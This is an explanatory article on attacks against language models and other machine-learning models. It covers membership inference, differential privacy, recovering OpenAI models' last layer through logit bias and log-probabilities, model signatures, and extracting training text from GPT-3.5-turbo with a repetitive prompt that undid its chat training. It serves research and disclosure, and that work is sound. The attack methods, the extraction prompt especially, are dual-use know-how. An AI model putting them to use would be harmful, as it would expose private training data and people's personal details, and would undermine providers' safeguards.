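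For example, suppose that a patient's "in" scores centre on 5 and the "out" scores on 2, both with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The target returns a probability of 98.9%, which is a score of 4.5. The height of a bell curve with spread 1 is proportional to e^(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance from the centre. The score is 0.5 from the "in" centre and 2.5 from the "out" centre, so the likelihood ratio is

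e^(−0.125) / e^(−3.125) = e³ ≈ 20.

The answer is therefore about 20 times as likely if the patient's record was in the training data as if it wasn't. The probability that the patient is a member also depends on how likely membership was before the query. If the hospital trained on 1% of the population, the odds before the query were 1 to 99. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. If it had trained on 10% of the population, the same answer would give about 69%.

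For a more typical patient, the two curves might both centre on 4.5. The ratio would then be 1, and the attacker would learn nothing from the same answer.

Carlini and colleagues reported that LiRA found ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates. Training models takes most of the computation, and they trained 1,024 of them to study how the curves differ between pictures.

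A model's owner may be able to gauge the risk without running the attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that LiRA's success closely tracked the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. Calculating that ratio takes little computation, but it describes the model as a whole and can't show which people are most exposed.

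### Some patients are much more exposed than others

Earlier studies of medical models had found membership inference no better than chance, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. In 2026, researchers in Germany and Britain measured the risk for each patient separately. TUM (2026) reported that attacks failed for a large share of the records but linked some patients to a model with nearly 100% certainty.

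Patients from underrepresented groups were significantly more likely to be at high risk, according to Imperial College London, whether the group was defined by disease, demographics or how a hospital had collected the data. Larger models put more patients at high risk. LiRA's two curves suggest a reason. If a model was trained on thousands of similar patients, removing one of their records barely changes its answer. But a patient with an unusual combination of symptoms may be the model's only example, so removing that record changes the answer a lot.

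Knowing that a person's record was in a model's training data can reveal their diagnosis, as can knowing that they took part in a study of a rare disease. Imperial gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether an immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer.

### Differential privacy

The limit that differential privacy puts on any one record's influence has an exact definition. Training has to involve some randomness, so the same data can produce many different models. Take two data sets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that *D* includes one extra record. A training procedure *A* is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set *S* of possible models,

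P[*A*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*A*(*D*′) is in *S*],

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. When ε is 0, the record has no effect at all. Larger values allow more influence and so give weaker protection.

This directly limits membership inference. Let *S* be all the models that would lead an attacker to flag the record. The chance of getting one of those models when the record is in the data is the true positive rate, and the chance when it isn't is the false positive rate. The definition therefore becomes

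true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate.

Applying the definition to the models that would *not* lead to a flag gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large: the true positive rate can't exceed 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false positive rate). Whichever limit is lower applies:

| False positive rate | Highest true positive rate, ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 2.0% | 99.97% |
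| 1% | 2.7% | 20% | 99.97% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 95% | 99.97% |

With ε = 1, an attack can multiply the odds of membership by at most e, about 2.7, however many shadow models the attacker trains. A patient with a 1% chance of being a member before the attack would have at most a 2.7% chance after it, compared with 17% in the LiRA example. With ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although actual attacks may fall far short of the limit.

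Owners usually get this protection by limiting how far each record can move the parameters in a training step and then adding random noise. (This method's guarantee normally includes a tiny extra term that the formulas above leave out.) The noise makes the model less accurate, and accuracy tends to fall most for small groups. To see why, suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with each disease at ε = 1. It could add noise that typically changes each count by about one, which makes no practical difference to 3,000 cases of pneumonia but could seriously distort a count of four cases of sarcoidosis. The private model is therefore likely to work worst for patients with rare diseases, who most need the protection.

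Shokri and colleagues warned that small values of ε might significantly reduce accuracy. The loss was still large in 2025, when Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with an ε of at most 2. Google said the model was about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee covered sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it was weaker for a long document or a fact that appeared in many sequences.

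### Language models that see each text once

LiRA is hard to use on language models because each shadow model takes about as much compute to train as the target. Researchers therefore tried tests that need less compute, such as checking the probability the target assigns to a text, but many of these did little better than guessing. It was unclear whether the tests were too weak or the models leaked too little.

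In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion parameters each, on text from a public collection of web pages. They attacked each target with 128 shadow models, after finding that using 256 barely helped.

They mainly report AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Like average accuracy, AUC has the weakness that it counts results at false positive rates too high to be useful.

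The main experiments followed common practice for large models. The researchers made a single pass over the data and used about 20 tokens for each parameter:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing every time, but its score never reached 0.7. The researchers had expected similar results at every size and couldn't fully explain the uneven pattern.

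Leakage increased when training departed from normal practice. A 44-million-parameter model trained once on its full data set had an AUC of 0.620. Training it twice on half the data, which kept the number of tokens processed the same, raised the AUC to 0.744. Ten passes raised the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. Repetition is more common when a company fine-tunes a model on a small set of its own documents. Even in the main experiments, texts that came late in training were easier to detect than early ones, and longer texts tended to be easier to detect than shorter ones.

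Although LiRA achieved an AUC of 0.65 overall, its decisions about individual texts were much less stable. For many texts in the training data, the chance that LiRA would correctly flag them was close to 50%, and the decision could flip if the researchers trained the target model again on the same data in a different order. The conference version of *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* describes many of these decisions as statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

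Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data in one experiment, 287 were not. Correctly identifying a training text also did not mean that an attacker could easily extract it from the model. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of the other 713.

Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what weaker attacks could achieve in the same setting. Applying that limit to commercial models requires some extrapolation. Those models are much larger, and the larger models in the study leaked more when the amount of training data was fixed. Commercial developers also don't disclose how often they repeat a text in training.

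### Testing commercial models through their text

Two attacks from 2026 appear to do far better with far less access. They need only the text that a commercial model returns, without shadow models or token probabilities.

*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) introduced an attack called SimMIA. The attacker shows the model the beginning of a text and asks several times for the next word. If the text reads "The treaty took effect in January" and the model, shown everything before "January", answers "January" in six of ten tries, the attacker estimates that word's probability at 60%. SimMIA can also give partial credit for words with similar meanings, such as "February". The attacker then adds the true word, rather than the model's guess, to the prompt and asks for the next one.

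The second attack, WPMIA, comes from Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*. It estimates the log probability of the whole text three times: on its own, after seven texts that the attacker believes were not in the training data, and after seven that the attacker believes were. The attacker subtracts the third estimate from the second and divides by the first. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

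| Target text | On its own | After non-members | After members | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | −2.0 | −2.6 | −1.9 | 0.35 |
| Non-member | −2.5 | −2.6 | −2.4 | 0.08 |

A high score counts as evidence that the record was in the training data. The method relies on an earlier observation that unfamiliar material in the prompt lowers the probability the model assigns to a training record more than it does for other records.

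Niu and colleagues tested WPMIA on three commercial models, with 120 short Wikipedia texts that they treated as members and 120 that they treated as non-members, some of which they set aside for use in the prompts:

| Model | AUC | True positive rate at 5% false positives | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.663 | 22.1% | $241 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% | $78 |
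| GPT-5-Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% | $267 |

The paper's headline result is an average true positive rate of 42%. Each text took about 1,000 requests, so testing one against GPT-5-Chat cost roughly a dollar. The version of SimMIA that counts only exact matches did even better on that model, finding 73.3% of the members.

A false positive rate of 5% is high for a test of this kind. If 1% of the texts an attacker checks are members, a text flagged by a test with WPMIA's average performance has only about an 8% chance of being a member. The sample was also too small to measure performance at much lower false positive rates, since 5% of 120 non-members is only six texts.

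### Old articles and new ones

The bigger problem is how the researchers chose the non-members. Developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't simply pick texts that the model hasn't seen. In their test set, Yi and Li labeled Wikipedia texts about events added in 2015 and 2016 as members and texts about events added between March and September 2025 as non-members. The models very probably trained on the first group, and the second was meant to be too recent for them to have seen.

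But the two groups then also differ in date. Someone could separate many of the texts by looking for names and events from 2025, without querying a model. Researchers call this a blind baseline. If it scores as well as an attack, the attack's score is not evidence that it can detect whether a text was in the training data.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) ran such comparisons on earlier attacks and found that the baselines did better. Hayes and colleagues cite the paper among several studies showing that using a cutoff date undermines published results. Some of those attacks had published AUCs of about 0.8, but the same kinds of attack often barely beat guessing when researchers draw members and non-members at random from the same source.

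WPMIA's prompts may make the date problem worse. The seven non-member texts in its prompt come from the same test set as the targets, so they describe events from 2025. The seven member texts describe events from a decade earlier. A text about 2025 will probably be easier to predict after other texts about 2025, whether or not the model trained on it. That alone would lower the text's score and make it look like a non-member.

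Niu and colleagues' own checks on an open model, using a similar test set divided by date, fit this explanation but don't prove it. The AUC was between 0.55 and 0.62 without the extra texts in the prompt and about 0.85 with them. It fell to 0.57 when the researchers replaced those texts with correctly labelled computer code from GitHub. They concluded that the added texts have to resemble the target, but code would also be no help if the attack mainly compares dates.

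SimMIA's results also varied widely with the type of text. On a collection of texts for testing open models, its AUC was between 0.81 and 0.91 for computer code and mathematics, but only between 0.52 and 0.57 for general web pages and comments from Hacker News, a technology forum. The test would therefore be of little use to an attacker trying to find out whether a model was trained on an ordinary web page.

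Niu and colleagues suggest that auditors who can't see the training data use documents published after the model's cutoff date as non-members. Real audits would then have the same difference in date between members and non-members. A fairer test would compare texts of the same age and type that had been randomly included in or left out of the training data. Hayes and colleagues could do this because they trained the models themselves.

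### Can a membership test prove that a company used a text?

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue against using a membership test as evidence that a company trained on a particular article. To be convincing, a writer who suspects this would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result when a model hasn't trained on the article, but the writer has no sound way to measure how often that happens.

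The direct way to measure the test's false positive rate would be to train many copies of the model on all its training data except the article and count how many still test positive. The writer doesn't know what the rest of that data was and couldn't afford the training anyway. LiRA has the same problem, because its "out" models are meant to be copies trained without the article. If the attacker trains them on different data, they may not show how the real model would have behaved without the article.

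The writer could instead run the test on other texts that the model hasn't seen, but they need to be otherwise comparable. Newer articles differ in date, and unpublished drafts by the same writer may be less polished and won't have been quoted online. A published article might score higher than its drafts only because the company trained on a review that quoted it. A low false positive rate on the drafts would then be little evidence that the test is reliable for the article.

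Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence that avoid this problem. One is a long passage from the text that the model outputs word for word, since it is very unlikely to produce the same passage by chance.

The other is a canary, a random piece of text that the writer plants in advance. For example, the writer could make up 1,000 random strings, pick one at random, hide it in the article's web page and keep the other 999 private. Later, the writer checks the probability the model assigns to each string. If the model never trained on the page, the published string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable. Because the string was picked at random, the writer knows this false positive rate without knowing anything about the rest of the training data.

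A canary has to be in place before the company collects its data, so it can't help with books and articles that are already in a model. The company might also remove the string while cleaning the data. And a model that saw the string only once may not have retained enough of it to rank it first, so a failed test wouldn't show that the company had left the page out.

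## Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's language models

Token probabilities, which membership tests use as evidence about a model's training data, also contain exact information about the model's last layer. Until March 2024, OpenAI's interface let customers collect enough of these probabilities to work out that layer's size and contents. An attacker who starts from the last layer only has to read outputs, whereas exact attacks on small neural networks start from the first layer and need control over its inputs.

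### How a language model ends

A language model turns the text it receives into a list of *h* numbers, the hidden vector. Its last layer is a matrix, *W*, with one row of *h* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the hidden vector by the matching number in the token's row and adds the products. The hidden size, *h*, is often a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens.

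Take a toy model with five tokens and *h* = 2. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (3, 4), (5, 0) and (4, −3), which give these logits:

| Token | Row of *W* | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| ran | (1, −1) | −1 | 5 | 7 |
| the | (2, 1) | 10 | 10 | 5 |

An attacker who sees only the three answers can work out that each number in the third is 1.25 times the corresponding number in the second minus 0.75 times the one in the first. For "ran", this gives 6.25 + 0.75 = 7. The pattern holds because the third hidden vector is the same mixture of the first two, and multiplying by *W* preserves mixtures. Every possible pair of numbers is some mixture of (3, 4) and (5, 0), so every answer this model can give is a mixture of the first two. The answers, each a list of five numbers, therefore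 all lie on one two-dimensional plane.

In a real model, the lists of 100,000 logits all lie in an *h*-dimensional space for the same reason. An attacker can therefore find *h* by collecting the logits for random prompts until each new list is a weighted sum of the earlier ones.

Because of rounding errors, no real answer is an exact mixture of others. The attacker therefore stacks the answers into a matrix and calculates its singular values, which measure how far the answers spread in each independent direction. The toy answers have singular values of 19.2, 9.0 and 0, so they spread in two directions. With rounding, the third value would be slightly above zero, and the attacker would look for the sharpest drop.

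Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested the attack on six open models whose hidden sizes they could check. For five of them, the measured size was within one of the true value. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden size of 768, but the attack measured 757. The researchers inspected the model and found that it used only 757 directions at its default precision, so the attack had measured the number of directions in use rather than the full hidden size.

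### Recovering *W*, up to an unknown matrix

The attacker can also recover a version of *W* from the collected answers. In the toy case, writing the first two answers side by side as columns gives the rows (3, 5) for "cat", (4, 0) for "dog" and (7, 5) for "sat". These rows are the true *W* multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix, *G*, whose columns are the two hidden vectors. The attacker never sees the hidden vectors and so doesn't know *G*. The real attack takes its version of *W* from the singular value calculation, which is more precise when there are more answers than *h*, but this version also differs from the true *W* by an unknown matrix.

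The attacker recovers *W* in an unknown coordinate system. The recovered row for "sat" is still the sum of the rows for "cat" and "dog", but angles and distances between rows aren't preserved. The true rows for "cat" and "dog" are at right angles, and the recovered ones aren't.

More queries can't fully remove the uncertainty. Carlini and colleagues proved that, in standard language model designs, the owner could rotate the coordinates of *W* and adjust the earlier layers to match without changing any output. An attacker could in principle narrow *G* down to such a rotation, but the researchers had no efficient way to do it.

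The missing matrix *G* is much smaller than *W*. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536 and a vocabulary of about 101,000 tokens, so *W* has about 156 million numbers and *G* has 2.4 million. Carlini and colleagues suggested that an attacker might be able to recover *G* too, because companies often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and only one choice of *G* would give every recovered weight a value that such a format allows. Finding that *G* is computationally hard in general, but may not be in every case.

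### Full logits from an interface that returned five

The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned all its logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias setting also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens by up to 100, to make the model use them more or less often. Together, these two features let customers recover all the logits.

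Suppose the toy model's interface returns only the top two tokens, and the attacker wants the logit of "ran" in the first answer. "Ran" is the least likely token, so the interface wouldn't normally return it. The attacker adds a bias of 20, which raises its logit from −1 to 19, and the interface returns "ran" and "the" with log-probabilities of about 0 and −9. Each log-probability is a logit minus the same unknown constant, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The logit of "the" is 9 below the biased logit of "ran", so it is 20 − 9 = 11 above the unbiased one, which matches the true logits of 10 and −1.

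Repeating this for every token gives all the logits relative to "the", which is enough for the attack. Each query returns five log-probabilities, one for the reference token and four for new tokens, so recovering all the logits for one prompt takes 25,000 queries for a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary.

Carlini and colleagues found several ways to make the attack cheaper. An attacker who wants only *h* can collect logits for slightly more than *h* tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. The attacker can also use the bias to force the model to write one token repeatedly. Each repetition lengthens the text, so a single request returns log-probabilities for many different prompts.

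### What the researchers recovered

The researchers attacked five OpenAI models, the only commercial ones for which they could get permission in advance:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
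| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The paper's summary gives a cost of under $2,000 for recovering GPT-3.5-turbo's matrix. This estimate is for the "instruct" version, and the chat version would have cost about four times as much.

OpenAI, which employed one of the researchers, confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right. To check the recovered matrices for ada and babbage, the team found the *G* that brought each one closest to OpenAI's weights and measured the remaining difference. The typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In the tests on open models, random weights had an error of about 0.02, roughly 30 to 40 times as large. The team then deleted the data. To protect the three newer models' weights, it didn't run the full attack on them, and it withheld the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request.

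Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently worked out the same attack. They ran it in February 2024 on a slightly later version of GPT-3.5-turbo and published an estimate of the model's hidden size. The interface didn't always give the same answer to the same query, as if it were choosing at random among several slightly different copies of the model. They told the copies apart by the gap in log-probability between the two most likely tokens, which the bias on other tokens doesn't affect.

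From nearly 6,000 full answers, they found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They nevertheless guessed that the true size was 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two. Any corrupted answers would also add directions that the model doesn't have, so errors could only raise the measurement.

The measurement of GPT-3.5-turbo's hidden size is stronger evidence than the guess that the exact size is 4,096, because hidden sizes aren't always powers of two. The hidden size of OpenAI's own babbage-002 isn't one, and neither are two of the four LLaMA sizes that Carlini and colleagues list (5,120 and 6,656). Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that GPT-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because known models with a hidden size of 4,096 tend to be that large. That inference depends on the guess, and OpenAI has confirmed neither. Outsiders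 may no longer be able to repeat either group's measurement, because OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists shutdown dates in September and October 2026 for the two chat versions they studied.

### What the last layer is worth

*W* converts hidden vectors into logits. Someone who has only *W* can't use it to answer a prompt, because they lack all the layers that produce the hidden vectors. If Finlayson and colleagues guessed right about GPT-3.5-turbo, *W* held about 6% of the parameters in use. It has a row for each token, so it doesn't contain passages of training text.

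The attack also can't continue to the next layer, because it relies on the last step being a plain multiplication, and the steps before it aren't. In a blog post about the work, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers answered "Probably not" when addressing whether the attack could be extended to the whole model. They saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the layer, and thought the result mattered mainly because nobody had previously taken exact parameters from a commercial language model.

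An attacker who knows the space that the answers lie in needs fewer queries for other attacks. If a fourth toy answer begins with 0 and 5, the attacker can calculate the remaining logits (5, −5 and 5) without asking for them. For a model like GPT-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would reduce the number of queries needed for a full answer from 25,000 to about 800. Full answers help an attacker who wants to train an imitation of the model or reconstruct a hidden prompt.

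### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues had the idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial interfaces. They notified the companies in December. Google changed its interface after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to the blog post, both companies restricted queries that combined log-probabilities with logit bias. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable.

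OpenAI kept both features but separated them. Customers found that a bias still affected which tokens the model generated but no longer changed the log-probabilities the API returned. *llm api probs*, a tutorial on recovering full outputs, now opens with a notice that its methods no longer apply.

The change made the attack more expensive but still possible. An attacker can ignore the log-probabilities and raise a token's bias little by little until the model writes that token. The bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the top one. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack is about ten times as expensive when biases and log-probabilities can't be combined. Finlayson and colleagues, who assumed a slower search, estimated that the cost for a model like GPT-3.5-turbo rises from $500 to about $16,000.

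The change also took a useful method away from honest users. A developer who wanted a model to grade multiple-choice answers could previously add 100 to the logits of the letters A to E and read the probabilities of exactly those five tokens. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer who had relied on this method asked for a way around the change. At about the same time, the interface began to return up to 20 log-probabilities instead of five, as a user noticed in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*. This is a partial substitute, since it helps only if the tokens the developer cares about are among the top 20.

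The other defences that Carlini and colleagues considered also have drawbacks. Removing logit bias altogether would stop the attack, but developers use it to keep a model's output in a required format. Adding noise to the logits makes them less useful to everyone. An owner could also disguise *h* by adding columns to *W* and feeding them random numbers too small to affect the output. The researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024.

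They also suggested replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which they believed would prevent the attack. However, someone who can ban tokens can rank the whole vocabulary by repeatedly asking for the most likely token and then banning it. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, showed that enough of these rankings reveal *h* and an approximate version of *W*, because tokens whose logits rise and fall together also move up and down the rankings together.

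This attack is far from practical. One reconstruction, of a model with only 70 million parameters, used 65,536 complete rankings. Collecting those by banning one token at a time would take more than three billion queries. Limiting how many tokens a customer can ban would also hinder the attack, which needs rankings thousands of tokens deep.

### What the major interfaces return in 2026

OpenAI's interface now rejects requests for log-probabilities from models that write out reasoning before answering. Developers in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* could get log-probabilities from models GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, but requests for more than one alternative per token often failed with a server error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists no setting that switches reasoning off, and the reseller CometAPI reports that OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability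 setting when moving to that model. OpenAI still lets developers set a logit bias between −100 and 100 on some models.

Google has changed its support for log-probabilities several times. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them as an official feature of Google's cloud service and encouraged developers to build on them. That October, users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that the feature had stopped working for Gemini 2.5 without notice, and one described almost a year of on-and-off access. It later worked again for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether its absence from newer models was a bug and was told it was intended. Google hasn't linked any of this to the attack on *W*, and protection against imitators would be an equally good reason to withhold log-probabilities.

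In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 log-probabilities to identify the number format of a model's logits. All 20 differ from the logits by the same constant, so they searched for a constant that would turn every value back into a number that a given format can store exactly. One query was enough to show that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

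### Identifying a model by its answers

The space that a model's answers lie in can also identify the model. In the toy model, the logit for "sat" equals the sum of the logits for "cat" and "dog", whatever the prompt. A model with a different *W* would break that rule. Finlayson and colleagues tested this in 2024 on versions of a small open model saved at different points in its training. A single full answer fitted the space of only the version that had produced it.

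A customer could use this to detect changes that a provider hasn't announced, by sending the same prompts at intervals and comparing the results:

| Logits for the same prompt | Space the answers lie in | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | A new hidden prompt, or an update that left *W* alone |
| Different | Different | An update to the whole model |

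An auditor could also catch a company selling access to someone else's open model in breach of the model's licence. The company could avoid detection by training the model a little further, which would change the space.

This signature is easy to forge, because anyone who has run the attack on *W* knows the space and can make up answers that lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore uses a second constraint. Nearly all modern language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer. The three toy hidden vectors all have length 5, so they lie on a circle, and *W* stretches that circle into an ellipse. A forger who knew only the plane might invent the answer (6, 2, 8, 4, 14), which obeys the rule for "sat". But its hidden vector, (6, 2), is too long, so the answer lies off the ellipse.

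Finlayson and colleagues tried the test on answers from four open models, after adjusting each answer to fit the other models' spaces. The model that produced each answer was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude.

To forge this signature by any known method, an attacker first has to find the ellipse, which takes many more answers than finding the space. The toy model needs five instead of two, and the number grows with the square of *h*. The researchers estimated the query fees at September 2025 prices:

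| Model | Answers needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1.2 million | About $1,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, if *h* is 4,650 | 10.8 million | About $150,000 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices | 33.6 million | About $16 million |

The calculation is a bigger obstacle than the fees. Its running time grows with the sixth power of *h*, so doubling *h* multiplies the time by 64. The largest case the researchers timed had 256 dimensions, and they extrapolated that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years. They say this makes forgery difficult but not impossible, since someone may find a faster method.

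They propose that providers give the ellipse to a trusted third party. If a customer sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied that its model had written it, the third party could check the recorded log-probabilities without seeing the prompt or the rest of the model. But the check applies to one token at a time, so a dishonest customer could splice together genuine outputs from different conversations. The third party would need another way to detect that, such as testing whether the later outputs are consistent with the earlier text.

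The method in the 2026 study by Finlayson and colleagues uses only the order of the tokens, not their probabilities. Each model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orderings, and the researchers proved that constructing a different *W* with the same set of orderings is NP-hard, which means nobody has a fast general method for it. One further training step on a small model changed this signature enough that none of the complete rankings they tested still fitted.

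Checking any of these signatures takes far more output than customers now get. Telling the open model Olmo 3 8B from a version with additional training required comparing the top 2,481 tokens of a ranking. OpenAI's interface returns at most 20, so a customer who suspects that a provider has swapped models can't use these methods without the provider's help.

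## Extracting training text from ChatGPT and other commercial models

A language model can reproduce some passages of its training text, although its last layer contains none of them. In 2023, researchers spent $200 on queries to GPT-3.5-turbo and got back more than 10,000 pieces of its training data, word for word. In 2025, another group got nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

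### How a model comes to store a text

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that the token that actually came next in the training text becomes slightly more probable. When a sentence occurs only once among trillions of tokens, the adjustments for other text usually outweigh its effect, but when it occurs thousands of times, its adjustments accumulate until the model gives almost all the probability to the correct token at every step. Anyone who types the start of the sentence will then probably get the rest.

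Training a model on the same data several times has a similar effect. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted a larger share of the training data from models trained on it more times.

Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that a model's parameters store statistical relationships, unlike the records in a database. The parameters don't contain training text in readable form, but when a model has memorised a text, those relationships are strong enough to regenerate it.

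A model can also learn a text's content without being able to reproduce it word for word. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave GPT-4.1 the opening of *A Game of Thrones* and asked it to continue. The model wrote a scene in which a tall, pale figure comes out of a dark wood and faces Ser Waymar Royce, as in the novel, but no passage followed the book's wording for long enough to count as a copy.

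In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) use a more exact standard, under which a model has memorised a text if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. They call it regurgitation when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended.

### Measuring memorisation

The usual test uses 100-token passages from the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checks whether it reproduces the next 50 (about 37 words) word for word. Repeating this with many passages gives the share of them that the model reproduces.

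A yes-or-no result hides a lot, because a language model normally picks its tokens partly at random. It may copy one passage on every third attempt and another on every millionth. A finer measure is the probability of the whole passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Small differences per token add up quickly:

| Typical probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Attempts needed on average |
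|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 3 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 50% | 0.00000000000009% | About a million billion |

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby* about careless people. Meta's Llama 1 30B and Microsoft's Phi 4 had both memorised the sentence. Given the first part, Llama had a 35% chance of finishing it exactly, so it would take fewer than three attempts on average, while Phi 4 would take more than 62.

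The calculation requires the probability of every token in the passage. Researchers can get these probabilities from a model they have downloaded, but few commercial services return enough of them.

### Ten thousand examples from GPT-3.5-turbo

In 2021, researchers extracted about 600 passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed each one by searching Google by hand. Nasr and colleagues later found that such attacks had worked much better than anyone realised, and that checking by hand had limited how many passages researchers could confirm.

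The researchers automated the check for memorised text by merging four public collections of training text into nine terabytes and sorting them so that any passage could be found quickly. They counted an output as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared exactly in the merged collection. To choose that length, they compared newly written news articles with older training text. Apart from quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that number to be safe.

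GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, looked safe at first. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated under the standard attack belonged to a matching passage, compared with 0.85% for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that behaves less like a chatbot.

The researchers then found a repetitive prompt that made the chat model stop writing conversationally and produce text resembling ordinary web pages. Some of that text was copied directly from its training data. They spent $200 to collect over 10,000 different examples of copied text. The longest, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long. Others included whole poems, paragraphs from novels, computer code and a bitcoin address.

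The researchers also checked 15,000 of the attack's outputs for personal data, such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays. They found that 16.9% contained personal details that also appeared in their collection. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% actually did. These rates describe text produced under attack and don't measure how often ordinary conversations would reveal personal data.

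Chat training had hidden the model's memorised text without removing it. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, gave the chat model everything except the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had written all of them during the attack. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75%. Developers train chatbots to answer users instead of continuing their text, and to refuse some requests. A company that ran only this standard test on its chat model would have concluded that the model had memorised very little.

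The matching method could confirm memorisation only for text in public collections, so it was bound to miss some memorised text. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, while their own collection contained 70. The method also couldn't show whether the model had memorised documents that had never been public, which would be a more serious leak.

The team told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The prompt didn't work on the other commercial models they tried. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, describes two attacks that undo a model's chat training. The attacks recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models.

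### Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim*

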